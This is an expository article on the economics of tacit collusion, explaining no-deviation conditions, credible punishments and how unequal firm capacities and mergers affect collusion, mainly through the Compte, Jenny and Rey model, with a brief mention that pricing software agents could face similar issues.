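# Unequal capacity and the power to punish in models of collusion, and what corresponds to capacity for AI agents

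## How a collusive agreement holds without outside enforcement

Collusion means that firms keep prices above the competitive level because each expects the others to punish it for undercutting. It is explicit when the firms agree on this in words, which makes the group a cartel, and tacit when they reach the same prices by watching one another, without discussing them. Buccirossi (2022), in the lecture notes *Theory of Collusion*, draws the legal line at communication, with explicit collusion illegal and tacit collusion legal. In both kinds, the firms have to punish cheating themselves, because no court will enforce a price-fixing contract.

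The members of a collusive agreement have to enforce it themselves, mainly by taking business away from any member that cheats. How much they can take depends on their capacity, the most that each firm can supply in a period. Small firms may be unable to take much from a large one, which makes an agreement among unequal firms harder to sustain. The same difficulty could arise among software agents that set prices or bid for work, since they too may differ in how much they can hurt one another.

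Buccirossi notes that colluding firms must also agree on a price and on how to divide the gains, and must keep outsiders and buyers from undermining the arrangement. The discussion below is mostly about enforcement, which capacity affects most directly.

### The repeated pricing game

Suppose a market has 100 buyers, each of whom wants one unit per period and will pay at most 1 for it. Two firms sell identical units with no production costs, and each could serve all 100 buyers. If both charge 1 and split the buyers equally, each earns 50 per period.

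If the two firms meet only once, either can charge slightly less than 1, win all 100 buyers and earn almost 100. The other firm expects this and will charge even less, and the undercutting stops only when the price reaches cost and both earn nothing.

Firms that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to keep an agreement. In 1956, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because cheating today would destroy future agreements worth more than the gain from cheating, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005) recounts in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) turned this idea into a definite strategy for firms in a supergame, which is one game repeated without end. Under this "trigger strategy", each firm charges the high price as long as every firm has done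 so. After any deviation, meaning a breach of the agreement for short-term gain, all the firms return to ordinary competition permanently.

Whether the agreement holds depends on how much the firms care about the future. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. At an interest rate of 25 per cent per period, for example, δ is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Any chance that the market will disappear has the same effect as a lower δ. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers two firms that an outside innovator may wipe out in any period. If that chance is 20 per cent, the firms behave as if δ were a fifth lower.

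In this simple game, the agreement collapses if the firms know which period is the last. Both undercut in that period because neither can be punished afterward. Since they will undercut then whatever happens, the threat of punishment also fails in the period before, and so on back to the first. The theory therefore assumes that the firms never know which period will be the last.

### The no-deviation condition

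Each firm in the agreement compares three profits: the collusive profit C, which it earns each period while everyone keeps the agreement; the deviation profit D, which it earns in the one period when it undercuts the others before they react; and the punishment profit P, which it earns in each period of the price war that follows.

Keeping the agreement is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

Deviating is worth D now and P in every later period:

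D + δP + δ²P + … = D + δP / (1 − δ).

The firm keeps to the agreement if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns that into C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, δ*, the lowest discount factor at which the firm will keep to the agreement. A higher δ* makes collusion harder. The denominator, D − P, is the sum of D − C, the firm's gain from deviating once, and C − P, its loss in every period of punishment. So δ* is the gain divided by the gain plus the per-period loss. If the two are equal, δ* is one half. Economists still use this condition routinely. For example, Escrihuela-Villar (2026) uses it in *On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution* to show that collusion gets harder as buyers switch more readily between products.

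For the two firms above, C is 50, D is 100 and P is 0. The gain from cheating is 50, the loss per period is 50, and δ* = 1/2. A firm with δ = 0.6 values the agreement at 50/0.4 = 125, which is more than the 100 it would get by cheating. At δ = 0.4 the agreement is worth about 83, so the firm cheats.

With n firms, each gets 100/n buyers under the agreement and could still grab all 100 by undercutting. The condition becomes

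δ* = (100 − 100/n) / 100 = 1 − 1/n.

Three firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to sustain collusion, and ten need 0.90. With more members, each firm gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, so it gains more by undercutting the others and loses less if collusion ends. Ivaldi and colleagues note that at a discount factor of 0.6, two firms could keep the monopoly price, while three would end up pricing at cost. Such an abrupt change is specific to this simple market, but collusion is generally harder to sustain with more firms.

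These thresholds are easy to meet when rivals react quickly. A δ* of one half corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per period, far above the weekly rate faced by firms that reset their prices every week. Delay raises the threshold because, as Buccirossi notes, a deviation that goes unnoticed for several periods stays profitable throughout. If the other firm needs two periods to react instead of one, the two-firm condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/2, and δ* rises from 0.50 to about 0.71. In effect, a "period" is the time rivals take to notice a deviation and respond.

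The condition has to hold for every member, so the agreement survives only if the most tempted member keeps to it. Suppose two firms split the buyers 60 to 40. The firm with 40 is more tempted because it has more customers to steal and less income to lose, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.6, while the firm with 60 needs only 0.4. This result depends on both firms being able to serve every buyer, and limits on capacity can reverse it.

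### Threats that members would carry out

A threat deters only if the others believe it. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that this requires good choices only along the path that play actually follows, so an equilibrium can rest on a threat that the threatener would not carry out. Reinhard Selten's stricter standard from 1965, subgame perfection, requires the strategies to be best replies from every point the game could reach, including after somebody has cheated, so a punishment that meets it is credible.

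Friedman's threat to return to competition is credible because once the other firm is pricing at cost, no price will earn more than zero, so joining the price war costs nothing. In many markets, though, ordinary competition leaves firms with a fair profit, perhaps because their brands differ or because capacity is short, and then a return to it may not deter anyone. Members may want a harsher punishment, such as selling below cost for a time. Ivaldi and colleagues mention an allegation from a European case, Compagnie Maritime Belge, that shipping companies chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the ships of one targeted company. Such campaigns also cost the punishers money, so the threat is credible only if they have a reason to carry it out.

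*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that threats to punish can be made credible by punishing players who fail to carry them out. In the paper's two-player construction, both players hold down each other's profits for a set number of periods after a deviation. With more players, the punishers may also need a reward afterwards. A costly price war can therefore be a credible threat if the firms are patient enough to care about what comes after it.

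A punishment can therefore fail in two ways. First, it may be too weak to deter cheating. Suppose our two firms respond to cheating with one period of war and then make peace. The threat is credible, but the cheat gains 50 now and loses 50 one period later, which is profitable for any δ below 1. At δ = 0.6, the war has to last three periods to make cheating unprofitable. Second, a punishment may be harsh enough to deter cheating if carried out, but not be credible because the punishers would do better by not carrying it out. Lengthening the war helps with the first problem but can make the second worse.

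No credible punishment can push a firm's average profit below its minmax profit, which Fudenberg and Maskin define as the smallest payoff the others can hold a player to when it responds as well as possible. In the market above, the minmax profit is zero, because a rival that can serve all 100 buyers at cost leaves the firm with no profitable customers. Fudenberg and Maskin's main result is close to the converse. If players are patient enough, any feasible division that gives everyone more than their minmax can be sustained, except in some degenerate games with more than two players. The result does not predict which of these outcomes a real industry will settle on, or whether its firms will collude at all.

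### What limits on capacity change

When neither firm can serve the whole market, capacity limits both what a deviator can gain and how much its rival can take away as punishment. A firm with 80 units cannot sell 100 however low its price. If its rival can supply only 80 of the 100 buyers, 20 are left over even when the rival gives its units away, and the firm can charge those 20 the full price of 1. Economists call these leftover buyers the firm's residual demand. The firm's minmax profit is therefore 20 instead of zero.

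With equal capacities the two effects can cancel, or one can outweigh the other:

| Firms | Capacity of each | Collusive profit | Deviation profit | Punishment profit | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 33.3 | 60 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | 40 | 20 | 0.33 |

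Spare capacity explains the pattern. A firm's gain from deviating equals its own spare capacity, the units it could make but does not sell under the agreement. Its loss in each period of punishment equals its rivals' spare capacity, as long as the rivals together cannot serve the whole market. Two equal firms have equal spare capacity, so the gain matches the loss at any capacity between 50 and 100. With three firms of 40 units each, a deviator faces two rivals' spare capacity, so the loss is twice the gain and the threshold drops to a third. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, show that the threshold is 1/n for n equal firms in this situation, so extra members make collusion easier, whereas they make it harder when capacity is ample.

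*Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (Brock and Scheinkman, 1985) gives every firm the same fixed capacity and varies the number of firms. The highest price the group could enforce did not simply fall as firms joined, because a new firm shrinks everyone's share but also adds capacity that would make a price war more damaging. A working version of the paper (Brock and Scheinkman, 1981) describes a group whose total capacity is only slightly above what a monopolist would sell. Near the monopoly level, a little extra output barely changes total profit, so even if every firm produced at full capacity forever, each would earn nearly what it earned under the agreement. The threat of a price war is therefore weak, and firms tend to defect.

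Lambson (1987), in *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, found that a credible punishment can be harsh enough to drive firms down to their minmax profits. Compte and colleagues describe this work as an extension of Brock and Scheinkman's analysis that also assumes equal capacities.

Neither model can show what happens among unequal firms, because both assume that all firms are the same size. Equal firms all face the same condition for keeping to the agreement, so none is more tempted to cheat than the others. Adding capacity to every firm raises the temptation to cheat and usually the punishment for cheating too, which is why extra capacity can make collusion either easier or harder to sustain. Models of equal firms are also a poor guide to mergers, since merging two of the firms produces one that is larger than the rest.

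Capacity can also move from one firm to another without changing the total. If two firms have 80 units each and 20 units move between them, one has 100 and the other 60. If they still split the buyers evenly, the large firm's gain from deviating rises from 30 to 50. Its profit during punishment also rises, from 20 to 40, because the small firm can now supply only 60 buyers. Both changes make it harder to keep the large firm in the agreement, and its discount-factor threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Ivaldi and colleagues say this is why the effect of unequal capacity is less ambiguous than the effect of capacity limits themselves.

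When capacities are unequal, punishment can also fail for a different reason against each firm. The small firm has too little capacity to punish the large one fully, since even if it sells all 60 of its units in a price war, its rival still has 40 buyers. The large firm has enough capacity to take every buyer from the small one, but it may be unwilling to, because it would have to sell to all 100 at a price close to zero when it could earn 40 from the leftover buyers. In a one-off contest it would never price below 0.40, where 100 sales bring in the same 40. The small firm can therefore price just under 0.40, sell its 60 units and earn about 24. To push the small firm's profit lower, the large firm would have to give up profit now in return for a later gain.

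In this example that hardly matters, because the small firm has only 10 units to gain by cheating and already stands to lose 26 in every period of ordinary competition. The danger to the agreement comes from the large firm. The members could give it more than half of the buyers, which would reduce its temptation to cheat but increase the small firm's. Compte and colleagues calculated the lowest threshold that any fixed division of the market can achieve.

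## The Compte, Jenny and Rey model of collusion with unequal capacities

If the two firms with 100 and 60 units split the 100 buyers evenly, they need a discount factor of at least 0.83 to sustain collusion. If they split the buyers in proportion to capacity, with 62.5 for the large firm and 37.5 for the small one, 0.625 is enough, and no other fixed split works with a lower discount factor. This is a special case of a result that Compte and colleagues published in the *European Economic Review* in 2002, which covers any number of firms with any capacities. Most earlier work dealt with either equal firms or pairs of firms, but there must be at least three firms before a merger for any competition to remain after it.

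### Assumptions

The market works as in the earlier examples, with identical buyers and no production costs, but there are now M buyers and any number of firms, each with a fixed capacity. The firms' combined capacity exceeds M, because otherwise every firm could sell its full capacity at a price of 1 and would have no reason to collude. In each period the firms set their prices simultaneously, and everyone then sees all the prices. Buyers go to the cheapest firm, and those it cannot serve go to the next cheapest. All firms have the same discount factor.

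A firm gains nothing from having more capacity than it needs to serve every buyer, so the model counts each firm's capacity only up to M. This capped amount is the firm's relevant capacity. Below, L is the relevant capacity of the largest firm and R is the combined capacity of all the others.

The most restrictive assumption is that, under the agreement, all members charge the same price in any given period and each serves a constant share of the buyers, even during price wars. Only the common price can change over time, though a firm that breaks the agreement can sell more than its share. This restriction means that every member loses the same fraction of its collusive profit in a price war. Without it, the harshest credible punishment depends on the capacities in ways that are hard to work out.

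### The two conditions

Suppose a firm serves *a* buyers under the agreement, so it earns *a* per period at the monopoly price of 1. Let *k* be its relevant capacity, and let *v* be the fraction of its collusive profit that it earns, on average, once a punishment begins. Because shares are constant, *v* is the same for every firm.

Condition (E) makes deviating unprofitable:

a ≥ (1 − δ)k + δva.

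This is the no-deviation condition of the simple pricing game, where *a* is the collusive profit, *k* is the deviation profit and *va* is the punishment profit.

Condition (P) limits the punishment:

va ≥ m.

Here *m* is the firm's minmax profit, which equals M minus its rivals' combined capacity, or zero if the rivals can serve everyone.

An agreement with constant shares has to meet both conditions for every member. Compte and colleagues prove that meeting them is also enough, by constructing a price war that sustains the agreement. All firms charge zero for some number of periods, then an intermediate price for one period, and then return to a price of 1. If any firm deviates during the war, the war restarts. A firm that deviates in the first period earns at most *m* and then faces the same war again, so it gains nothing as long as the war as a whole is worth at least *m* to it, which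 is condition (P). Deviating later is even less attractive because the return to a price of 1 is closer.

Dividing (E) by *a* and rearranging gives

δ / (1 − δ) ≥ (k/a − 1) / (1 − v).

The numerator is the firm's proportional gain from deviating, and the denominator is the share of its profit it loses in each period of punishment. The threshold depends on the largest proportional gain in the group and on the lowest *v* that condition (P) allows.

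If R ≥ M, the smaller firms can serve the whole market between them, and so can the rivals of any other firm. Every minmax profit is then zero, and a war can take away everything (v = 0). The gain from deviating is all that matters. The best the members can do is to equalise it by sharing buyers in proportion to relevant capacity, which gives

δ* = 1 − M / (total relevant capacity).

If R ≤ M, the largest firm always has M − R buyers left to it. Suppose again that the members share buyers in proportion to relevant capacity. The group's total spare capacity is L + R − M, of which the largest firm has the fraction L/(L + R) and the others have R/(L + R). As in the earlier examples, the largest firm's gain from cheating equals its own spare capacity, and its loss in each period of punishment equals its rivals' spare capacity. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss,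 so the total cancels out:

δ* = L / (L + R).

The two formulas agree when R = M. When R is smaller, the threshold is the largest firm's share of relevant capacity. It does not depend on the number of small firms or how they divide R.

### Why proportional shares work best

When R is below M, sharing buyers in proportion to capacity equalises the members' temptation to cheat, but punishment is harshest if they share in proportion to minmax profits, which gives the largest firm more. The more that firm earns under the agreement, the larger the fraction it loses when it falls back on its M − R leftover buyers.

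Compte and colleagues show that the first concern wins. Let *a* now be the number of buyers the largest firm serves. Combining (E) and (P) for that firm gives

δ ≥ (L − a) / (L + R − M),

and adding up the conditions for all the other firms gives

δ ≥ a / M.

Giving the largest firm more buyers makes its own condition for colluding easier to meet but makes the other firms' conditions harder to meet, because they have fewer buyers to lose and more to steal. The lowest δ that sustains collusion occurs where the two bounds are equal, at a = ML/(L + R), which is the largest firm's share of buyers in proportion to its capacity.

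For example, suppose three firms have capacities of 60, 40 and 30, and there are 100 buyers. The largest firm's proportional share is 46.2 buyers, and at that share the threshold discount factor is 0.46. If the members give the largest firm 50 buyers, the two smaller firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to keep colluding. If they give it only 42, the largest firm needs at least 0.60.

At the threshold, no other division of the market can sustain collusion. More patient firms can bargain over a range of divisions. With capacities of 100 and 60, the small firm has to serve exactly 37.5 buyers when δ is 0.625. At 0.7 it can serve anything from 30 to 42, and at 0.9 anything from 10 to 54, so the smaller firm could have the larger share.

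### Three markets with the same total capacity

The next table compares three ways of dividing 130 units of capacity among three firms that face 100 buyers. The profits shown are the largest firm's.

| Capacities | R | Collusive profit | Gain from cheating | Loss per period of punishment | Share of profit kept in punishment | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.3, 43.3, 43.3 | 86.7 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40% | 0.33 |
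| 60, 40, 30 | 70 | 46.2 | 13.8 | 16.2 | 65% | 0.46 |
| 70, 30, 30 | 60 | 53.8 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 74% | 0.54 |

The gain and the loss always add up to 30, the group's spare capacity, but the markets differ in how that capacity is divided among the firms. In the equal market, each firm's two rivals together have twice its spare capacity. In the 70-30-30 market, the largest firm has more spare capacity than its two rivals combined, so it loses less in a period of punishment than it gained by cheating.

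These thresholds are low, since even 0.54 corresponds to an interest rate of about 86 per cent per period. Compte and colleagues say they care about the ranking of the thresholds and not their level, since many other things affect the level. For instance, if firms observe or change prices only once every ten periods, the three thresholds rise to about 0.90, 0.93 and 0.94. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps between thresholds become small, and unequal capacity decides the outcome only for firms whose discount factor falls in one of those gaps.

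### What makes the largest firm hard to deter

When the members split buyers evenly, as in the pair with 100 and 60 units, the largest firm has the most to gain from cheating and the least to fear from punishment. This is the usual summary of the result, but it is misleading for the agreement that gives the lowest threshold.

With proportional shares, every firm in all three markets can raise its sales by the same 30 per cent if it cheats. The largest firm gains more units than the others, but it also has more units at stake. Since shares stay constant during a price war, every firm also keeps the same fraction of its profit. All the firms therefore face the same no-deviation condition. Fonseca and Normann, in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, derive the threshold more simply by assuming that firms respond to cheating with ordinary competition forever. They also find that the incentive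 to keep the agreement is the same for all firms, as do Garrod and Olczak (2017) in an extension of the model, in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*.

The largest firm is still the problem, because its residual demand limits how much a price war can hurt it. In the 60-40-30 market, its rivals can supply only 70 buyers, which leaves it the other 30. No punishment can therefore push its profit below 30, which is 65 per cent of its collusive profit of 46.2. The firm with 40 units can count on only 10 buyers, a third of what it serves under the agreement, and the firm with 30 units can count on none. Fonseca and Normann point out that harsher punishments would lower the discount factors that the smaller firms need but not the one that the largest needs, because it is already at its minmax.

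When δ is at the threshold of 0.46, the harshest price war in the 60-40-30 market lasts one period, at a price of 0.35. The largest firm earns about 16 in that period and 46 in every later one, a discounted average of exactly 30. If the war were any longer or the price any lower, the firm would earn more by ignoring it and selling at the full price to the 30 buyers its rivals can't serve. Patient firms can sustain a longer war because they put more weight on the profits that follow it. At δ = 0.9, the war has four periods at a price of zero and a fifth at about 0.91, but the largest firm's average profit is still 30.

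### When the large firm has to do the punishing

Those leftover buyers also make the largest firm reluctant to punish, as they did in the market with 100 and 60 units. In the 60-40-30 market, the rivals of the firm with 30 units can supply all 100 buyers, so in principle they could hold its profit to zero. But whenever the largest firm charges a positive price, the small firm can charge slightly less and sell all 30 of its units. To keep the small firm's profit at zero, the largest firm would have to charge zero in every period and earn nothing. It could instead earn 30 by charging the full price to its leftover buyers, so its threat to keep charging zero is not credible at any discount factor.

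Compte and colleagues generalize this in Proposition 4.2, which does not assume constant shares. It applies when total capacity is less than nM/(n − 1), or 150 units with three firms and 100 buyers. In such a market, the threshold discount factor for n equal firms is 1/n. Unequal firms cannot sustain the monopoly price at that discount factor if the smallest has less than (1 − 1/n) times the capacity of the largest, or less than two-thirds with three firms.

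The proof works by contradiction. At δ = 1/n, collusion is possible only if the members can hold every firm to its minmax. Suppose three firms with capacities of 55, 40 and 35 serve 100 buyers. The smallest firm's minmax is 5, because its rivals can supply 95 of the buyers. To hold it to 5, the largest firm must begin the punishment at a price of no more than 5/35, or about 0.14, because at any higher price the smallest firm could undercut and earn more than 5. So the largest firm earns at most 55 × 0.14, or about 8, in that period. Even if it then sold all 55 units at a price of 1 forever, its average payoff at δ = 1/3, including the punishment period, would be about 23.6 per period, less than the 25 it can secure by refusing to take part. The firms therefore cannot hold the smallest one to its minmax, and collusion needs a discount factor above 1/3.

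This obstacle differs from the one behind L/(L + R) and needs a different remedy. Giving the small firms more total capacity would help deter the large firm from cheating, but deterring a small firm depends on how much profit the large firm would give up by starting a price war.

### Adding, moving and merging capacity

The two formulas give the effect of any change in capacity. The table below covers changes small enough to keep R on the same side of M.

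| Change | Effect on collusion if R < M | Effect on collusion if R > M |
|---|---|---|
| A small firm adds capacity | Easier | Harder, unless it could already serve everyone |
| The largest firm adds capacity | Harder, unless it could already serve everyone | Harder, unless it could already serve everyone |
| Capacity moves from a small firm to the largest | Harder | No change, or easier if only the largest could already serve everyone |

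If the three firms' capacities are 60, 40 and 30, adding ten units to the smallest firm lowers the threshold from 0.46 to 0.43, because the largest firm's rivals can then punish it more severely. Adding ten units to the largest firm instead raises the threshold to 0.50. Moving ten units from the middle firm to the largest raises it to 0.54, because this increases the largest firm's temptation to deviate and reduces its rivals' power to punish it. Moving capacity between the two smaller firms does not change the threshold.

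When R is above M, the smaller firms can already take every buyer from the largest one. Extra capacity cannot make the punishment harsher, so it only adds to the temptation to cheat.

A fall in demand also has different effects in the two cases. In the 60-40-30 market, the threshold is 0.46 for any number of buyers between 70 and 130, because having fewer buyers increases the spare capacity of the cheat and the punishers in equal proportion. If the number of buyers drops to 60, the smaller firms can serve everyone, so the temptation to cheat keeps growing but the punishment does not, and the threshold rises to 0.54. If the largest firm has more capacity than there are buyers and R is still below M, a fall in demand makes collusion easier, because it reduces what the largest firm could sell by cheating but leaves its rivals' capacity as useful for punishment as before.

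A merger reduces the number of firms, which by itself makes collusion easier, but it often also makes the remaining firms less equal, which makes collusion harder. When R is below M, the second effect always outweighs the first if the merger involves the largest firm. If the firms with 60 and 30 units merge, the remaining firms have 90 and 40 units, and the threshold rises from 0.46 to 0.69. If the two smaller firms merge instead, they become the largest firm, with 70 units, and the threshold rises to 0.54. The threshold stays the same only if a merger leaves the largest firm's capacity and rank unchanged.

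The conventional view is correct when capacity is ample. If each of three firms can serve the whole market, a merger of two of them lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.50. Compte and colleagues go further and state that a merger can only make collusion easier when R is at least M, but this holds only if R is still at least M after the merger. For example, if three firms have 60 units each and there are 100 buyers, R is 120 and the threshold is 0.44. If two of the firms merge, their remaining rival has only 60 units, so R falls below M and the threshold rises to 0.63. Collusion gets harder even without the assumption of constant shares, because no agreement between the two remaining firms could work below 0.50.

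These results conflict with the standard ways of screening mergers. The Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares, is lowest when firms are equal, so equality counts as a sign of competition. In the model, collusion is easiest when firms are equal, if capacity is tight. The results also conflict with a common remedy, in which the merging firms sell some capacity to a competitor to keep the market balanced. The sale prevents one firm from dominating, but it may give the remaining firms enough capacity to punish each other, which helps sustain collusion. Compte and colleagues apply this reasoning to Nestlé's takeover of Perrier.

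### When inequality makes collusion easier

Proposition 4.1 characterizes the division of a given total capacity among n firms that is best for collusion. If total capacity is at most nM/(n − 1), equal capacities are best. Above that level, the smaller firms together should first be able to serve the whole market, so that punishment is as harsh as possible. Subject to this, relevant capacity should be as small as possible, so that firms gain little by cheating.

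For a given total up to 2M, every division in which R is at least M gives the same threshold. With 100 buyers and 180 units, for instance, the threshold is 0.44 for both 60-60-60 and 80-50-50, so capacities can be fairly unequal without making collusion harder.

With three or more firms and a total capacity above 2M, inequality helps collusion. Suppose there are 100 buyers and 300 units of capacity. Three firms with 100 units each have a threshold of 0.67. If two of them have 50 units and the third has 200, the threshold drops to 0.50. The two small firms can still take every buyer from the large one, so the threat against it is as strong as before. But half of the large firm's capacity is useless, since there are only 100 buyers. The agreement gives the large firm 50 buyers and the small firms 25 each, so any firm that cheats can double its sales, whereas in the equal market it could triple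 them.

Collusion is easiest to sustain when R equals M. If the small firms shrink to 40 units each, the large firm still has 20 buyers in a price war, and the threshold rises to 0.56. Once the small firms have fewer than 25 units each, collusion is harder than among three equal firms. Compte and colleagues prove that when total capacity exceeds 2M, the same divisions of capacity are best for collusion even without the assumption of constant shares.

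### Prices when collusion fails

How much a higher threshold helps buyers depends on how strongly the firms compete when collusion fails. The leftover buyers who protect the largest firm from punishment also protect it from competition.

In the 60-40-30 market without any agreement, the largest firm can earn 30 by selling only to the buyers the other two can't serve, so it never charges less than 0.50. The others can sell their full capacity at just under 0.50, earning about 20 and 15. At any fixed set of prices, firms would want to undercut or raise their prices, so in equilibrium they vary them unpredictably between 0.50 and 1. Their expected profits are 30, 20 and 15, a total of 65, so the average price across the 100 buyers is 0.65.

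Fonseca and Normann give the general formula. Without an agreement, the average price as a fraction of the monopoly price is

(M − R) × (total capacity) / (M × capacity of the largest firm).

It gives 40 per cent for the equal market, 65 per cent for 60-40-30 and 74 per cent for 70-30-30. These match the percentages in the earlier table because, in these markets, the harshest punishment with constant shares leaves each firm with exactly what it would earn under ordinary competition, which is too weak here to make the punishment severe.

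Firms that are not patient enough for the monopoly price cannot save the agreement by settling for less. In the 60-40-30 market, a price of 0.80 would need a discount factor of 0.62 instead of 0.46. It reduces what the largest firm earns under the agreement but not the 30 it can earn without one. So in each market the price is either 1 or the competitive average, depending on δ:

| δ | 43.3, 43.3, 43.3 | 60, 40, 30 | 70, 30, 30 |
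|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whether inequality helps buyers depends on whether the firms would otherwise have colluded. At δ = 0.5, moving capacity to the largest firm ends collusion and lowers the price from 1 to 0.74. At δ = 0.3, the firms would not have colluded anyway, and the same move nearly doubles the price. At δ = 0.4, buyers do best in the middle market, which is just unequal enough to prevent collusion.

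Competition authorities call a merger's effect on collusion its coordinated effect, and the extra market power of the merged firm acting alone its unilateral effect. In this model the two effects work in opposite directions whenever R is below M. The merger that turned 60-40-30 into 90-40 raised the threshold to 0.69, but it also raised the average price without collusion from 0.65 to 0.87, so buyers would gain little if an agreement failed. Compte and colleagues acknowledge that when the small firms have hardly any capacity, industry profit is close to the monopoly level anyway, and whether the firms collude hardly matters.

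In the model, a market where firms collude is worse for buyers than one where they don't, unless the second is a complete monopoly, because colluding firms charge the monopoly price in every period. Garrod and Olczak show that this ranking can reverse when firms cannot see each other's prices.

### What constant shares leave unproved

The threshold L/(L + R) applies to agreements with constant shares, and unequal firms might do better with a more flexible agreement. Compte and colleagues show that their punishments are always at least as effective as a permanent return to ordinary competition, and sometimes more effective. But a price war that costs every firm the same fraction of its profit cannot single out the firm that cheated. In the 60-40-30 market, it leaves the smallest firm with 65 per cent of its collusive profit, no matter how little that firm could secure on its own.

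Garrod and Olczak note that if buyers divide in proportion to capacity, no punishment can lower the threshold further, since the largest firm is already at its minmax. Lowering it further requires dividing the buyers differently. If the members could punish small firms more harshly, those firms would accept fewer buyers, and the members could give the difference to the largest firm to keep it from deviating. Lambson (1994) found this pattern in *Some Results on Optimal Penal Codes in Asymmetric Bertrand Supergames*. When no firm can serve the whole market and the harshest credible punishments only just sustain collusion, the largest firm uses a larger fraction of its capacity than the others do.

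It is uncertain how much lower the threshold could go. Adding up the no-deviation conditions with every firm at its minmax gives a floor of 0.33 for both the 60-40-30 and the 70-30-30 markets, the same as for equal firms. By Proposition 4.2, neither market can sustain collusion at that floor, because its smallest firm has less than two-thirds of the largest firm's capacity. The true threshold is therefore above 0.33 in both markets, and at most 0.46 in the 60-40-30 market and 0.54 in the 70-30-30 market. Both markets are worse for collusion than one with equal capacities, but the model does not prove that 70-30-30 is worse than 60-40-30 once shares can vary.

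Even the first of these conclusions is in doubt when capacities differ only slightly. With capacities of 45, 43 and 42, constant shares give a threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.33. But Lambson (1995), in *Optimal Penal Codes in Nearly Symmetrical Bertrand Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, found that minmax punishments are "almost always" available when firms are nearly equal. If they are available in this market, the threshold would stay at 0.33. The case that inequality hinders collusion is therefore much stronger when the differences are large.

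The requirement that all members charge the same price also excludes some arrangements that firms might prefer. Dechenaux and Kovenock (2003), in *Endogenous Rationing, Price Dispersion, and Collusion in Capacity Constrained Supergames*, let two firms choose both a price and a limit on how much to sell. For many pairs of capacities, the smaller firm does best under an agreement in which it undercuts its rival and holds back some of its output. In the Compte, Jenny and Rey model, that price cut would be cheating. Dechenaux, in *Essays on collusion with capacity constrained firms*, constructs two-phase punishments that in many cases hold both firms in a duopoly to their minmax profits. These punishments sustain collusion at some discount factors where those in earlier work do not.

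## Models with other punishments, other kinds of competition and hidden price cuts

The threshold L/(L + R) assumes identical goods, competition on price, visible prices and constant shares. Other economists have dropped one or more of these assumptions, and in most of their models inequality still hinders collusion, although the largest firm is not always the obstacle.

### Harsher punishments for individual firms

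Lambson (1994) drops the requirement of constant shares and looks for the harshest credible punishment for each firm separately. That punishment leaves the largest firm with exactly its minmax profit. Smaller firms keep more than theirs unless all the firms are very patient, according to Compte and colleagues' summary of the result.

Harsher punishments for small firms help only by letting the members give the largest firm more buyers. With 100 buyers, the nearly equal firms with capacities of 45, 43 and 42 units have minmax profits of 15, 13 and 12. If the members could hold each firm to its minmax profit and shared buyers in proportion to capacity, the largest firm would need a discount factor of 0.35 and the smallest only 0.32. If they moved a fraction of a buyer to the largest firm, making the shares 35, 33 and 32, a discount factor of 0.33 would be enough for all three, the same as for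 three equal firms. The largest firm would then use 78 per cent of its capacity and the smallest 76 per cent, which is the pattern Lambson found for collusion that is only just sustainable.

No other division works at 0.33, and an even split would need 0.39. This may explain why Compte and colleagues cite Lambson's 1995 paper as showing that a slight asymmetry hurts collusion, although that paper found that minmax punishments nearly always survive small differences. Both claims can be true if the members cannot fine-tune their shares.

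For larger differences in capacity, Lambson's 1994 paper gives only a bound on how hard the members can punish small firms. It uses punishments proportional to capacity, and Compte and colleagues note that their own punishments are just as effective.

Lambson's 1994 paper also covers one large firm facing a "competitive fringe" of firms too small to influence the price. In this case, the large firm may leave much of its capacity idle to keep the price up, while the small firms run close to full capacity.

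### A permanent return to competition

Many models use Friedman's simpler threat of a permanent return to competition. With two firms, this threat has the same effect as the Compte, Jenny and Rey price war, because both leave the firms with the same profits.

With three firms, the choice of punishment can matter. Suppose the capacities are 70, 50 and 30, and there are 100 buyers. A constant-share price war can cut every firm's profit to 43 per cent of its collusive level, which is 8.6 for the smallest firm. Ordinary competition cuts the two larger firms' profits by the same proportion, but Compte and colleagues found that in markets like this one it leaves the smallest firm with more than the price war does. If the firms share collusive sales in proportion to capacity, the smallest firm is then the hardest to deter, and the group needs a discount factor above the 0.47 that L/(L + R) gives.

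In *Excess Capacity and Collusion* (1990), Davidson and Deneckere used the permanent threat in a model where firms choose their capacities before competing on price, and collude on price but not on investment. The setting comes from a 1987 model by Benoît and Krishna, in which firms have excess capacity in every collusive equilibrium. Idle capacity is expensive, but without it neither firm could take sales from the other. Compte and colleagues report that Davidson and Deneckere found collusion harder for two firms with unequal capacities, both in the 1990 paper and in one from 1984.

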